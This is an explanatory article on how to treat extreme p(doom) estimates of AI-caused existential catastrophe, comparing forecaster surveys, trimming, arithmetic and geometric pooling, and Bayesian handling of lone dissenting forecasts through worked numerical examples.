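# Whether to keep or discard extreme estimates of existential catastrophe

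## What counts as an extreme estimate and why the range depends on it

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Many researchers, forecasters and company heads have estimated the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause one, which people in the field call p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Their estimates vary unusually widely. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), individual estimates range from effectively zero to near certainty.

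A government deciding how strictly to regulate AI, or a foundation deciding how much safety research to fund, usually wants a plausible range, meaning the probabilities of existential catastrophe that it treats as open. Setting this range requires deciding whether to keep the highest and lowest estimates. Keeping them all produces a range that covers nearly everything from 0 to 100%, which is too wide to be useful. Discarding some makes the range usable, but whoever discards them is betting that the people who gave those estimates were wrong.

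An extreme estimate is one that lies far from the others in a collection, whether very high or near zero. It is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose ten engineers inspect a dam. Nine put the chance of a failure this year at about one in a thousand, and the tenth says one in three. The tenth may have misread a gauge, which would make the number noise, the part of an estimate that comes from error, carelessness or selection and has no bearing on the true risk. Or the tenth may be the only one who climbed down and saw a crack. The number would then contain a tail signal, which is information about an unlikely but grave possibility that one estimator has and most others lack. Similarly, an engineer who says one in a billion may have misplaced a decimal point or may know that the owners drained the reservoir last week.

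### Averaging, admitting and acting

Arguments about extreme estimates often conflate three decisions: which estimates to average, which to include in the range, and which to act on. Analysts can handle outliers in several ways when they compute an average. Trimming removes the highest and lowest estimates. Capping, which statisticians call winsorizing, replaces an extreme estimate with the nearest non-extreme one. Down-weighting keeps the estimate but gives it less than equal weight.

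A range, unlike an average, contains the estimates the decision-maker will not rule out, so an estimate that barely affects the average can still belong in the range. Some decision-makers never settle on a single number. They work with a set of priors, which are the probability assignments they are unwilling to choose between.

Action depends on costs and stakes as well as on probabilities. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) modelled a planner who acts for all of humankind and found that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of doom even if that risk were low. Two people could therefore disagree widely about the probability and still fund the same research. The decision rule also matters. Under a worst-case rule, also called maxmin expected utility, the decision-maker compares each act's lowest expected value across the set of priors and picks the act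 for which it is highest, so admitting one pessimistic estimate may settle the choice. Anyone who accepts fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough gain or loss outweighs any ordinary certain benefit, will hesitate to discard even a tiny probability.

### How far the estimates spread

The most detailed evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run from June to October 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction. According to Hadshar's write-up of the AI results, the 169 participants included experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and similar threats, as well as superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-term forecasting questions. They worked in teams through four stages and competed for prizes for persuasive written reasons. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, the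 organisers rewarded participants on long-range questions for predicting what the other participants would answer.

The question on AI extinction asked for the chance that AI would cut the human population below 5,000. For 2100, the median superforecaster said 0.38% and the median AI expert 3%, though only 29 AI experts answered. The ratio between the two medians was larger for nearer dates, with 0.03% against 1.1% for 2050 and 0.0001% against 0.02% for 2030. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in months of argument. Despite their different estimates, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers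 asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks.

Medians don't show most of the disagreement. Half the superforecasters answered below 0.38%, and their answers differed by many powers of ten. The highest superforecaster answer was about 100 billion times the lowest non-zero one. Seven participants, six of them superforecasters, entered exactly zero. Excluding the zeros, the answers of experts and superforecasters together ranged from about one in 100 billion to about 92%. Removing the top and bottom 5% of these answers narrows the range to between about one in a million and 37%, which cuts the maximum by more than half and raises the minimum nearly 100,000-fold.

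All these forecasts predate ChatGPT, which was released a month after the tournament closed on 31 October 2022. Later collections contain forecasts from other groups, usually about other events.

The 2023 figure for AI researchers comes from a survey of 2,778 of them, 1,321 of whom answered the question about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares their answers with those of an audience at Harvard University, who were asked a nearly identical question. In August 2025 METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a pilot with 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, in which the superforecasters' median p(doom) for 2100 was 0.15%. The organisers asked for intuitive impressions, not worked-out forecasts, and METR warns that some of the pilot's averages are fragile because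 participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The newest panel is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which asked experts between May and June 2026 about a catastrophe, caused by AI, in which more than 10% of people die within five years. Their answers depended on how fast AI advances up to 2030.

| Group | Asked in | Event and deadline | Median |
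|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, tournament | 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, tournament | 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, survey | 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI experts, panel | 2026 | More than 10% of people dead within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
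| Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, before 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at the Harvard event | Published 2026 | Nearly as for the 2023 survey | In the 40–60% band |

The summit brings together people who lead work on such risks. Fifty-nine of them agreed to share their answers, which ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine put the chance at 70% or more. The last column can't be read as a trend over time, because the groups and the questions change from row to row. For example, the panel's event is much less severe than extinction, so its probability should be higher.

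### Who stands at the two ends

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, according to Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. People quote the figure without a deadline, and they mean different things by "doom". Scribner notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that advanced AI would be lethal, states the position as a conditional in the title of a 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superintelligent AI. The title gives an event and a condition but no date.

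A conditional estimate needs converting before it can be included with unconditional ones. Someone who is 95% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, but sees only a 10% chance that anyone builds it by a given year, has a p(doom) from superintelligence of 9.5% by that year, which is hardly extreme. In the tournament's follow-up, superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.225% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, which rose to 1% when they assumed that by 2070 AI could replace human labour or transform the world as much as that would.

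At the other end of the range, the philosopher David Thorstad, when pressed for a number in 2021, gave 0.00002% by 2070, or one in five million. Readers on a forum where people discuss AI risk reacted with disbelief, but his estimate would not have ranked in the lowest tenth of those given by the tournament's superforecasters. Hadshar also lists estimates by 2120 of 0.0005% from Fodor and 10% from the philosopher Toby Ord, though Ord's covers the broader event of existential catastrophe.

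Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, compares AI doom with other risks instead of giving a number. Scribner quotes a 2026 remark of his that any guess is a wild one but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The superforecasters' median for a nuclear catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 4%, so a person could agree with the remark and still hold a p(doom) of 1%. LeCun has also ranked extinction by AI below extinction by an asteroid, which implies a much lower upper limit of under one in a million this century.

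Several of the best-known figures fall between the two ends. Scribner lists estimates of about 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% (for a catastrophic outcome) from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks. Hinton added that anybody who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

### Extreme compared with whom, and on what scale

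*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on giving AI systems the aims their developers intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. That estimate is unremarkable among people who work on AI safety, since the summit's median was 25%, though for a wider event and a longer period. Superforecasters would consider it extreme. Their tournament median for extinction by 2050, a later date than Hubinger's, was 0.03%, more than 300 times lower. Whether an estimate is extreme also depends on its deadline. If the risk stayed constant from decade to decade, which few people expect, 10% per decade would add up to about 54% by 2100, which would put Hubinger in roughly the top quarter of the summit too.

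Whether an estimate looks extreme depends as much on the scale as on the other estimates it is compared with. On a percentage scale, 0.001% and 1% are less than one point apart. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal factors, they are a factor of 1,000 apart. Forecasters often work with odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and with log-odds, the logarithm of that ratio. In log-odds, 0.001% is as far below 1% as 91% is above it. One common way to combine estimates, the geometric mean of odds, averages the log-odds and converts the result back to a probability, so very small estimates lower the result more than they would in a plain average.

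The table below measures three estimates from two medians, taking each figure at face value and ignoring the differences in event and deadline.

| Estimate | From the superforecasters' 0.38% | From the summit's 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy, 99.99% | 99.6 points; odds 2.6 million times higher | 75 points; odds 30,000 times higher |
| Hubinger, taken as 10% | 9.6 points; odds 29 times higher | 15 points; odds 3 times lower |
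| Thorstad, 0.00002% | 0.4 points; odds 19,000 times lower | 25 points; odds 1.7 million times lower |

Measured by odds, Yampolskiy's estimate is a greater outlier than Thorstad's among the superforecasters, but a lesser one among the summit's attendees. Measured in percentage points, Yampolskiy's is the greater outlier in both groups. A rule such as "drop anything more than five points from the median" would remove Hubinger's estimate from the superforecasters' collection, but it could never remove a near-zero one, because the median is 0.38% and no estimate can be more than 0.38 points below it.

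Percentage points seem better for working out what is at stake, because they track expected losses. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.001% chance to 80,000. Log-odds seem better for deciding which estimates are extreme, because the question here is whether someone has evidence that others lack, and log-odds track evidence. To move a reasonable person from 0.001% to 1%, an observation would have to be about 1,000 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The scale should be chosen before anyone checks whose estimates it would exclude.

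### The case for discarding and the case for keeping

Those who would discard extreme estimates point to error and selection. If most people's answers contain small errors and a few contain large ones, the large errors will be overrepresented among the extreme estimates. Large errors are likely on this subject because forecasters will not live to see whether their forecasts for 2100 were right and, as Hinton concedes, the numbers are gut feelings. Consistent with this, Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, where events could soon prove them wrong, and that they overestimated how worried the others were. Changing only the wording of a question can shift answers by orders of magnitude. Selection also skews the estimates, because people who already fear a catastrophe are more likely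 to attend a summit about it. Very low estimates can be unreliable too. Taken literally, an answer of exactly zero means that no evidence could change it, but the participant probably just rounded down.

Those who would keep extreme estimates reply that a correct early warning would also be far from the other estimates. Agreement among the majority is weak evidence when nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, and majorities have already underestimated the pace of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Insiders may also know things that outsiders do not. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic prompted Hubinger's remark, wrote that executives and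 senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and admit to fear in private. If so, the moderate public numbers are the distorted ones. The same argument supports keeping very low estimates. *Will AI kill us all* (Klainerman, 2026), a sceptical essay by a mathematician, argues that AI systems which improve parts of themselves under human direction are a long way from any process that could sustain its own improvement. Many of the high estimates assume such a process, so if Klainerman is right, a near-zero estimate could come from someone who has seen a flaw in a premise that the others share.

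## Measuring how much one extreme estimate changes the result

An analyst can measure how much an extreme estimate matters by computing the result with and without it, before asking whether the estimate is right. If the two results are close, the analyst can keep the average without deciding whether the estimate is noise or a tail signal. If they are far apart, one person's answer is strongly affecting the result and deserves scrutiny. The outcome depends heavily on the kind of average used, because removing the same two people's estimates can lower one average and raise another.

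### An invented panel

Suppose ten people estimate the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. Their answers are 0.0001%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 95%. They all have the same event and deadline in mind, unlike the people in most real collections of estimates, so any change in the result comes only from the numbers.

The arithmetic mean is the familiar average, the sum of the n probabilities divided by n:

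A = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n

For the geometric mean of odds, with oᵢ standing for each person's odds, the steps are:

oᵢ = pᵢ ÷ (1 − pᵢ)

G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = G ÷ (1 + G)

For example, an answer of 20% becomes odds of 0.25, and 95% becomes odds of 19. The tenth root of the product of all ten odds is 0.0172, which converts back to 1.7%. The median is the middle answer or, in a panel of ten, the midpoint of the fifth and sixth.

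| Estimates included | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 14.0% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Without the 95% | 5.0% | 0.78% | 3% |
| Without the 0.0001% | 15.5% | 4.8% | 5% |
| Without either | 5.6% | 2.4% | 4% |

The 95% estimate contributes 9.5 of the 14.0 percentage points in the arithmetic mean. The 0.0001% estimate has little effect on that mean, which rises to 15.5% whether we leave out that estimate or the 0.1% one. Both the highest and lowest estimates affect the geometric mean of odds, but the lowest affects it more. Leaving out the 0.0001% nearly triples the result, while leaving out the 95% cuts it by about half.

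Removing the highest and lowest of the ten estimates lowers the arithmetic mean from 14.0% to 5.6% but raises the geometric mean of odds from 1.7% to 2.4%. This closes most of the gap between the two averages, taking the arithmetic mean from about eight times the geometric mean of odds to a little over twice.

Removing one respondent shifts the median by only half a place in the ranking, however extreme their answer was. The median would still be 4% if the top answer were 21% instead of 95%. This makes the median hard to distort, but an extreme estimate that reflects real information would also affect it no more than a mildly different one would.

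Removing one estimate at a time can understate the influence of extreme estimates when two of them lie on the same side. If the 20% in the panel were 90%, the arithmetic mean would be 21.0%. Removing only the 95% would lower the mean to 12.7%, while removing both the 95% and the 90% would lower it to 3.1%. An analyst should therefore also try removing extremes in pairs or small groups.

### Floors and vetoes

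In an arithmetic mean, an estimate q with weight w contributes w × q to the result. No probability is negative, so the other estimates can't bring the result below that contribution. If one member of a ten-person panel has a weight of one-tenth and gives an estimate of 95%, the panel's mean is at least 9.5%, even if the other nine people all say zero.

A near-zero estimate can only lower the result. At a weight of one-tenth, it lowers the result by at most a tenth of what the other estimates would give without it. It also keeps the result from exceeding about 90%, but that limit matters only in a panel where nearly everyone else expects a catastrophe.

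The geometric mean of odds has no such floor. Multiplying one person's odds by a factor k multiplies the pooled odds by k to the power w. In a panel of ten, each thousandfold cut in one person's odds halves the pooled odds. If the panel member with the lowest estimate cut it from one in a million to one in a billion, the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.7% to 0.86%, while the arithmetic mean would stay at 14.0%.

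An answer of exactly zero brings the geometric mean of odds to zero, whatever the other answers are, and an answer of exactly 100% brings it to 100%. If a panel contains both, the formula is undefined. For this reason, Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, define this way of combining two people's opinions only when there is at least one outcome that both consider possible. In the 2022 tournament, the seven zeros would bring the average of all the answers to zero. Anyone who wants to use this average has to replace or drop the zeros first, and so has to decide how to treat some of the extreme estimates before calculating it.

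How much an estimate shifts the result here depends on how far its odds are from the rest, whether it is near zero or near certainty. The 0.0001% shifts the result more than the 95% because its odds are about 24,000 times lower than the pooled odds of the middle eight, while those of the 95% are about 780 times higher. If the member with the highest estimate had said 99.99%, as Yampolskiy does, that estimate would have shifted the result more than the 0.0001%, and the panel's result would have been 3.1%.

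A larger panel weakens both kinds of influence, but not equally. In a hypothetical panel of 169 people, the number who took part in the tournament, 168 give the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. If the last person says 95%, the arithmetic mean rises to 0.94%, about two and a half times what the others gave. If the last person says one in 100 billion, the geometric mean of odds falls by only about 11%. So in a large group of mostly low estimates, a lone high estimate distorts the arithmetic mean more than a lone tiny one distorts the geometric mean of odds. An exact zero still forces the geometric mean of odds to zero, however large the group.

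Extreme estimates have the most influence when the result is a range. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) describes a way to combine opinions without averaging them, in which the group's opinion is every probability from the lowest of its members' answers to the highest. For the invented panel, this interval runs from 0.0001% to 95%, and the eight people in the middle have no effect on it. Without the two extremes, it runs from 0.1% to 20%. An analyst who reports a range should therefore repeat the check on its endpoints, especially if someone will base a decision on it.

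### Forecasts of a nuclear strike on London

Trimming had a large effect on a real forecast from March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine. Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group with a strong record, wanted to know whether people should leave major cities. It asked eight forecasters, five of them its own members, to estimate the risk of dying in a nuclear explosion in London within the next month. The group left out the highest and lowest estimates because the outliers were so extreme, then combined the rest using the geometric mean of odds.

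The result was 24 micromorts, where one micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. It matches the product of four component probabilities:

- a nuclear war between Russia and NATO within the month (0.067%)
- a strike on central London, given such a war (18%)
- a failure to get out in time (25%)
- death, for someone still in the city when the bomb fell (78%)

Samotsvety reports in a footnote that the result was 3.1 micromorts with the extremes included. Removing the highest and lowest forecasts raised it about eightfold. The highest forecast, 112.5 micromorts, was less than five times the trimmed result, while the lowest, 0.0001 micromorts (one in ten billion), was 240,000 times smaller than the trimmed result. Trimming raised the result because the lowest forecast had pulled it down far more than the highest had pulled it up.

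An arithmetic mean of all eight forecasts would have been at least 14 micromorts, because the highest forecast alone contributes that much. London was not hit, but that was almost certain under both figures, so the outcome doesn't show which was better. The outside opinions that Samotsvety collected give slightly more support to the trimmed figure. A nuclear expert's estimate was about ten times higher than 24 micromorts, although the group attributed much of the gap to assumptions about evacuation and to how the expert had combined earlier estimates.

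That October, seven forecasters estimated the probability that a nuclear weapon would hit London during the month. Their estimates were 1%, 0.125%, 0.12%, 0.1%, 0.056%, 0.014% and 0.000001%, and anyone can use them to repeat the calculation.

| Forecasts included | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.20% | 0.020% |
| Without the highest and lowest | 0.083% | 0.066% |

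Trimming the extremes lowered one average and raised the other, as it did in the invented panel. The two averages differed tenfold with the extremes included and by about a quarter without them.

### A survey that split the risk into steps

Extreme answers gain influence when people estimate a risk in stages and an analyst multiplies their estimates together. In a 2022 survey, 42 readers of online forums about AI risk answered questions about the chance that an out-of-control AI would cause an existential catastrophe, assuming that someone builds AI of human-level generality. The survey split the route to catastrophe into six steps, including that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones and that a power-seeking system would gain enough power to disempower humanity. Respondents gave a probability for each step, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

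The analyst then built 5,000 artificial forecasts, each by picking one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplying the answers. These forecasts had a geometric mean of odds of 1.6% and an arithmetic mean of about 9.7%. When the analyst removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, the geometric mean of odds rose to roughly 7%. Removing high answers can only lower the result, so the whole rise must come from removing the low ones.

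Very low answers matter so much because the analyst multiplies the steps' probabilities. One very low answer makes the whole product very low, and the other steps can't make up for it, since no probability exceeds 100%. If one respondent in ten gives a very low answer at each of the six steps, about 47% of the artificial forecasts will contain at least one such answer. Picking answers at random also mixes the views of people who disagree. When the analyst multiplied each respondent's own six answers instead, the geometric mean of odds was 2.3% and the arithmetic mean was 17.3%.

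The formula doesn't work with answers of 0% or 100%, so the analyst had also changed these to 1% and 99%. As a result, a respondent who wrote 0% counted as less extreme than one who wrote 0.1%. The headline figure of 1.6% therefore depended on a small share of very low answers, the choice of average, and the decision to mix respondents.

### The dispute over the two averages

Those who prefer the geometric mean of odds object that the arithmetic mean wastes information. Suppose an outsider puts the chance of some event at 10%, and an insider with private information puts it at 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%. If the insider had said 0.01%, the arithmetic mean would have barely changed, to 5.005%, even though a well-reasoned move from 0.1% to 0.01% requires evidence about ten times as strong. The geometric mean of odds would have fallen from 1.04% to 0.33%.

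The geometric mean of odds also gives a group the same answer whether its members update on new evidence and then combine their opinions, or combine first and then update. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss this property, which is called external Bayesianity. Suppose two people put the probability of a catastrophe at 1% and 50%, and both learn something that is twice as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The geometric mean of their odds gives 16.7% in either order. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities gives 34.3% if they update first and 40.6% if they combine first.

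The geometric mean of odds has the better record, too. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily, the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome averaged 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. The advantage is small, and the forecasts ranged only from 1% to 99%, so the test included no estimates near one in a million. The geometric mean of odds also tends to give more confident answers than the arithmetic mean, which would have helped here because Metaculus users were underconfident before 2020.

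*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay defending the arithmetic mean, starts from a different situation, in which someone has several models of the world and thinks that one is roughly right but doesn't know which. The probability of the event is then the arithmetic mean of the models' probabilities, each weighted by the chance that its model is right. Anyone who gives each member of the invented panel a one-in-ten chance of having the right model has to accept 14.0%. To get a lower figure, they need a reason to trust the model behind the 95% less than the others.

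The essay also points out that an unreliable source has a bounded effect on an average of probabilities but can move an average of log-odds without limit. This matters for decisions because expected losses are proportional to probability. If one trusted adviser puts the risk at 10% and another puts it at one in a billion, the geometric mean of odds is about 0.001%. A government that followed this estimate would reject a precaution worth taking at a risk of 1%, even though one of its two advisers puts the risk at 10%.

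A more extreme number doesn't necessarily rest on stronger evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who predict the exact sequence of the next 20 tosses of a coin. One gives every sequence the same probability, about one in a million, while the other gives 10% to one particular sequence. The 10% is the more moderate number, but it implies special knowledge, because without such knowledge any given sequence has about a one in a million chance. Similarly, whether 95% or 0.0001% is the bolder estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe depends on how likely a catastrophe seemed before anyone looked at the evidence.

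Elkin and Pettigrew question whether external Bayesianity is desirable. New evidence can show that some people understood the subject better than others, and the weights should then change. They cite a theorem that gives the new weights for an arithmetic mean. Each person's new weight is proportional to their old weight times the probability they had given to what happened. Suppose two people with equal weights gave the tournament's figures for AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, 2.3% for the superforecaster and 8.6% for the expert. After the gold medal, the expert's weight would rise from 50% to 79%. One event is little evidence, but a run of such events could give a dissenter most of the weight.

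The geometric approach can also change a probability that everyone agrees on when a question has more than two answers. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two people both give a 50% chance of no rain but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. Combining their opinions geometrically over the three possibilities gives a 52% chance of no rain. A survey that split AI catastrophe into accident and misuse could likewise produce a different total from one that asked about catastrophe as a whole.

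Pettigrew and Weisberg show that arithmetic and geometric averaging can agree when each is applied to the right quantity. Suppose two observers start with no view about how often a coin lands heads. One sees no heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 20 heads in a different 100. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are about 1% and 21%. The arithmetic mean is 10.8%, close to the 10.4% that someone who had seen all 200 tosses would give. The geometric mean of the odds gives only 4.8%. But if the observers geometrically combine their opinions about how biased the coin is, and then calculate the chance of heads, they also get 10.8%. The geometric method thus works well for theories about how large a risk is, even where it fails for the prediction of a single event. The comparison with AI is loose because there is no sample of past AI catastrophes to count.

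The choice of average depends on why the estimates differ. Forecasters who have seen the same arguments and weighed them all into one number are more like the people in the Metaculus test, so the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default for them. Near-zero estimates have a large effect on that mean, and an analyst who uses it should check them with particular care. The widest disagreements about AI seem to come more from different models of the world. Klainerman doubts that AI systems could sustain their own improvement, while many of the people with high estimates assume that they could, and averaging their log-odds doesn't describe a world in which either side is right. The arithmetic mean seems better for such disagreements, and the high estimates then need the closest check. Calculating both averages, with and without the extreme estimates, shows how much the result depends on the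 analyst's judgement. For the invented panel, the results range from 0.78% to 15.5%.

Sometimes neither average is right. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who both start at 50% and move to 25% after collecting independent evidence. Each expert's evidence favours "no" by three to one, so together it favours "no" by nine to one. The combined probability should therefore be 10%, but both averages give 25%.

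We also can't tell whether a lone high estimate is a mistake by applying a formula to the numbers alone. In the discussion below the essay, one commenter imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery with random numbers. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket seem well worth buying. Another commenter replies with the same ten numbers for a different question, the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine people base their estimates on how rarely a sequence of that length would occur by chance. The tenth gives a higher estimate after looking the sequence up in a database and finding it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19.

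## Working out when a lone estimate is evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much more weight someone like the tenth person in the virus example deserves. It gives the amount by which a report should change a probability:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if the danger is real ÷ chance of the report if it is not)

Statisticians call the part in brackets the likelihood ratio. A report with a ratio of 20 multiplies the odds by 20, while a report that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

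### An alarm that nobody else sounds

In an invented example, there is a 5% chance that a hidden hazard exists, or odds of 1 to 19. One member of a group of ten sounds the alarm. This person would do so 60% of the time if the hazard were real and 3% of the time if it were not, so the likelihood ratio is 20. The alarm raises the odds to 20 to 19, a probability of about 51%.

This calculation assumes that the other nine could not have seen the hazard, so their silence is uninformative. Suppose instead that each of them had the same 60% chance of noticing it and speaking up. Each would then have a 40% chance of staying silent if the hazard is real and a 97% chance if it isn't, so each silent colleague multiplies the odds by 0.41. Four silent colleagues would be enough to outweigh the alarm. All nine multiply the odds by about 0.00034, which lowers the probability to about 0.04%, far below its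 starting value.

Most real cases lie between these two. The table keeps everyone's false alarm rate at 3% and varies only the others' ability to notice the hazard.

| Chance that each of the other nine sounds the alarm if the hazard is real | Probability of the hazard after one alarm and nine silences |
|---|---|
| 3% (they are blind to it) | 51% |
| 5% | 47% |
| 20% | 16% |
| 60% | 0.04% |

An outsider often doesn't know which row applies. Suppose that if the hazard exists, there is a 10% chance that only the dissenter was in a position to see it and a 90% chance that all ten were. After one alarm and nine silences, the probability of the hazard is about 9.6%, nearly double the original 5%. It would stay at 5% if the chance that only the dissenter could see the hazard were about one in 20, which is one divided by the alarm's likelihood ratio. So even a small doubt about what the majority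 could see can make a good dissenter's alarm count as evidence. A habitual alarmist who raises false alarms 30% of the time has a likelihood ratio of only 2, so their alarm raises the probability only if the others were more likely than not unable to see the hazard.

The nine silences also count as nine pieces of evidence only if the nine people looked separately. If they all relied on one inspector's report, their silences together count as one, and the probability after the alarm is about 30% instead of 0.04%. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, the philosopher Elga (2006) accepts that the opinions of 99 equally able people who all disagree with you should swamp your own, but only if they assessed the question independently.

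When someone gives an extreme estimate of p(doom), the number of people who disagree matters less than what they have examined. A low estimate is real evidence against a particular danger if it comes from someone who has worked through the argument for that danger and rejected it, but it is little or no evidence if that person has never encountered the argument.

### A lone all-clear

The same arithmetic applies to a lone near-zero estimate, with a hidden safeguard instead of a hidden hazard. Suppose a group puts the chance of some catastrophe at 20%, unless a safeguard exists that would make it impossible. The safeguard has a 5% chance of existing, so the overall risk is 19%. One member says the risk is zero. They would say this 60% of the time if the safeguard existed and 3% of the time if it didn't.

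If nobody else could have seen the safeguard, the probability that it exists rises to 51% and the risk falls to 9.7%. If the other nine had the same chance of seeing it and reported nothing, the safeguard almost certainly doesn't exist, and the risk rises slightly, to 20%. Here too, the lone report counts as evidence only if the others were unlikely to see what the dissenter saw.

Even the credible all-clear only halves the risk, though. Lowering it from 19% to 0.0001% would require 99.9995% confidence that the safeguard exists. Starting from 5% confidence, that takes a likelihood ratio of about 3.8 million, so the dissenter could give a mistaken all-clear no more than once in 3.8 million cases. By comparison, moving from 5% to 95% in the alarm example takes a likelihood ratio of 361. Someone can therefore learn a good deal from a near-zero estimate without coming close to adopting it. The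 evidence needed depends on the starting point, however. Someone who starts with a risk estimate of one in a million needs no further evidence to hold a near-zero estimate, but would need a likelihood ratio of 19 million to reach 95%.

Near-zero estimates are also hard to justify because they require ruling out every route to catastrophe, while a high estimate needs only one plausible route. For example, Klainerman doubts the case for self-improving AI. If someone put the risk at 20%, with 15 percentage points from scenarios involving self-improvement, and Klainerman persuaded them to drop all 15, their estimate would still be 5%. However, each route usually depends on several steps all succeeding, so a sceptic can rule out a route by showing that one step would fail. A sceptic who showed this for a step shared by every route could justify a very low estimate.

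### Following, averaging or ignoring a distant report

Unlike an alarm, which only signals yes or no, a p(doom) is a number that can lie any distance from the others. Statisticians have studied what to do with a distant number since Bruno de Finetti took up the Bayesian treatment of outliers in 1961. Philip Dawid in 1973 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1979 worked out conditions under which a sufficiently distant observation loses its influence. *Bayesian Heavy-tailed Models and Conflict Resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews some 50 years of this work.

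The theory starts with the prior, which is the decision-maker's spread of beliefs about the true risk before hearing the report, and the spread of errors that the person giving the report might make. Each spread has tails, the regions far from its centre. The tails of a normal distribution, or bell curve, thin out extremely fast, while those of a heavy-tailed distribution thin out slowly, so very large deviations are rare but not astonishing.

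Suppose the prior is centred on odds of 1 to 100, or about 1%, and each step up the scale multiplies the odds by ten. A report of 50% is then two steps above the centre, 99% is four above, 99.99% is six above, and 0.0001% is four below. The table gives the new central estimate under three assumptions about the tails. Each estimate is the average log-odds after the report, converted back to a probability. The normal curves have a standard deviation of one step, and the heavy-tailed curves are Cauchy distributions with a scale of one step.

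| Report | Both normal | Errors have the heavier tail | Prior has the heavier tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 5% | 16% |
| 99% | 50% | 3.5% | 96% |
| 99.99% | 91% | 2.2% | 99.98% |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.27% | 0.0004% |

When both distributions are normal, the new estimate lies halfway between the prior and the report in log-odds, however far apart they are. A single report of 99.99% therefore raises the estimate from 1% to 91%. When the errors have the heavier tail, a report of 99.99% has less effect than a report of 50%, because the estimate moves back toward the prior as the report gets further from it. When the prior has the heavier tail, the estimate moves almost all the way to the report.

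When a report is six steps from the prior, the tails of the two distributions determine the most likely explanation. If both distributions are normal, a six-step error in the report alone is about 8,000 times less likely than the prior and the report each being off by three steps. The calculation therefore attributes half the gap to each. If only the error distribution is heavy-tailed, a six-step error is only 37 times less likely than no error at all. That makes it about 24 times as likely as the three-and-three split, so the calculation attributes nearly all of the gap to the report. If only the prior is heavy-tailed, it attributes nearly all of the gap to the prior.

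The geometric mean of odds works like the column for two normal curves, so using it on a distant estimate assumes that enormous errors and enormous surprises are both practically impossible. Giving the speaker less weight reduces the effect but keeps it proportional to distance. At a weight of one-tenth, the 99.99% report moves the combined estimate only to 3.8%, but a report twice as far away would move the log-odds twice as much. An answer of exactly zero is infinitely far away in log-odds, so it forces the geometric mean to zero, whereas under heavy-tailed errors it has no influence.

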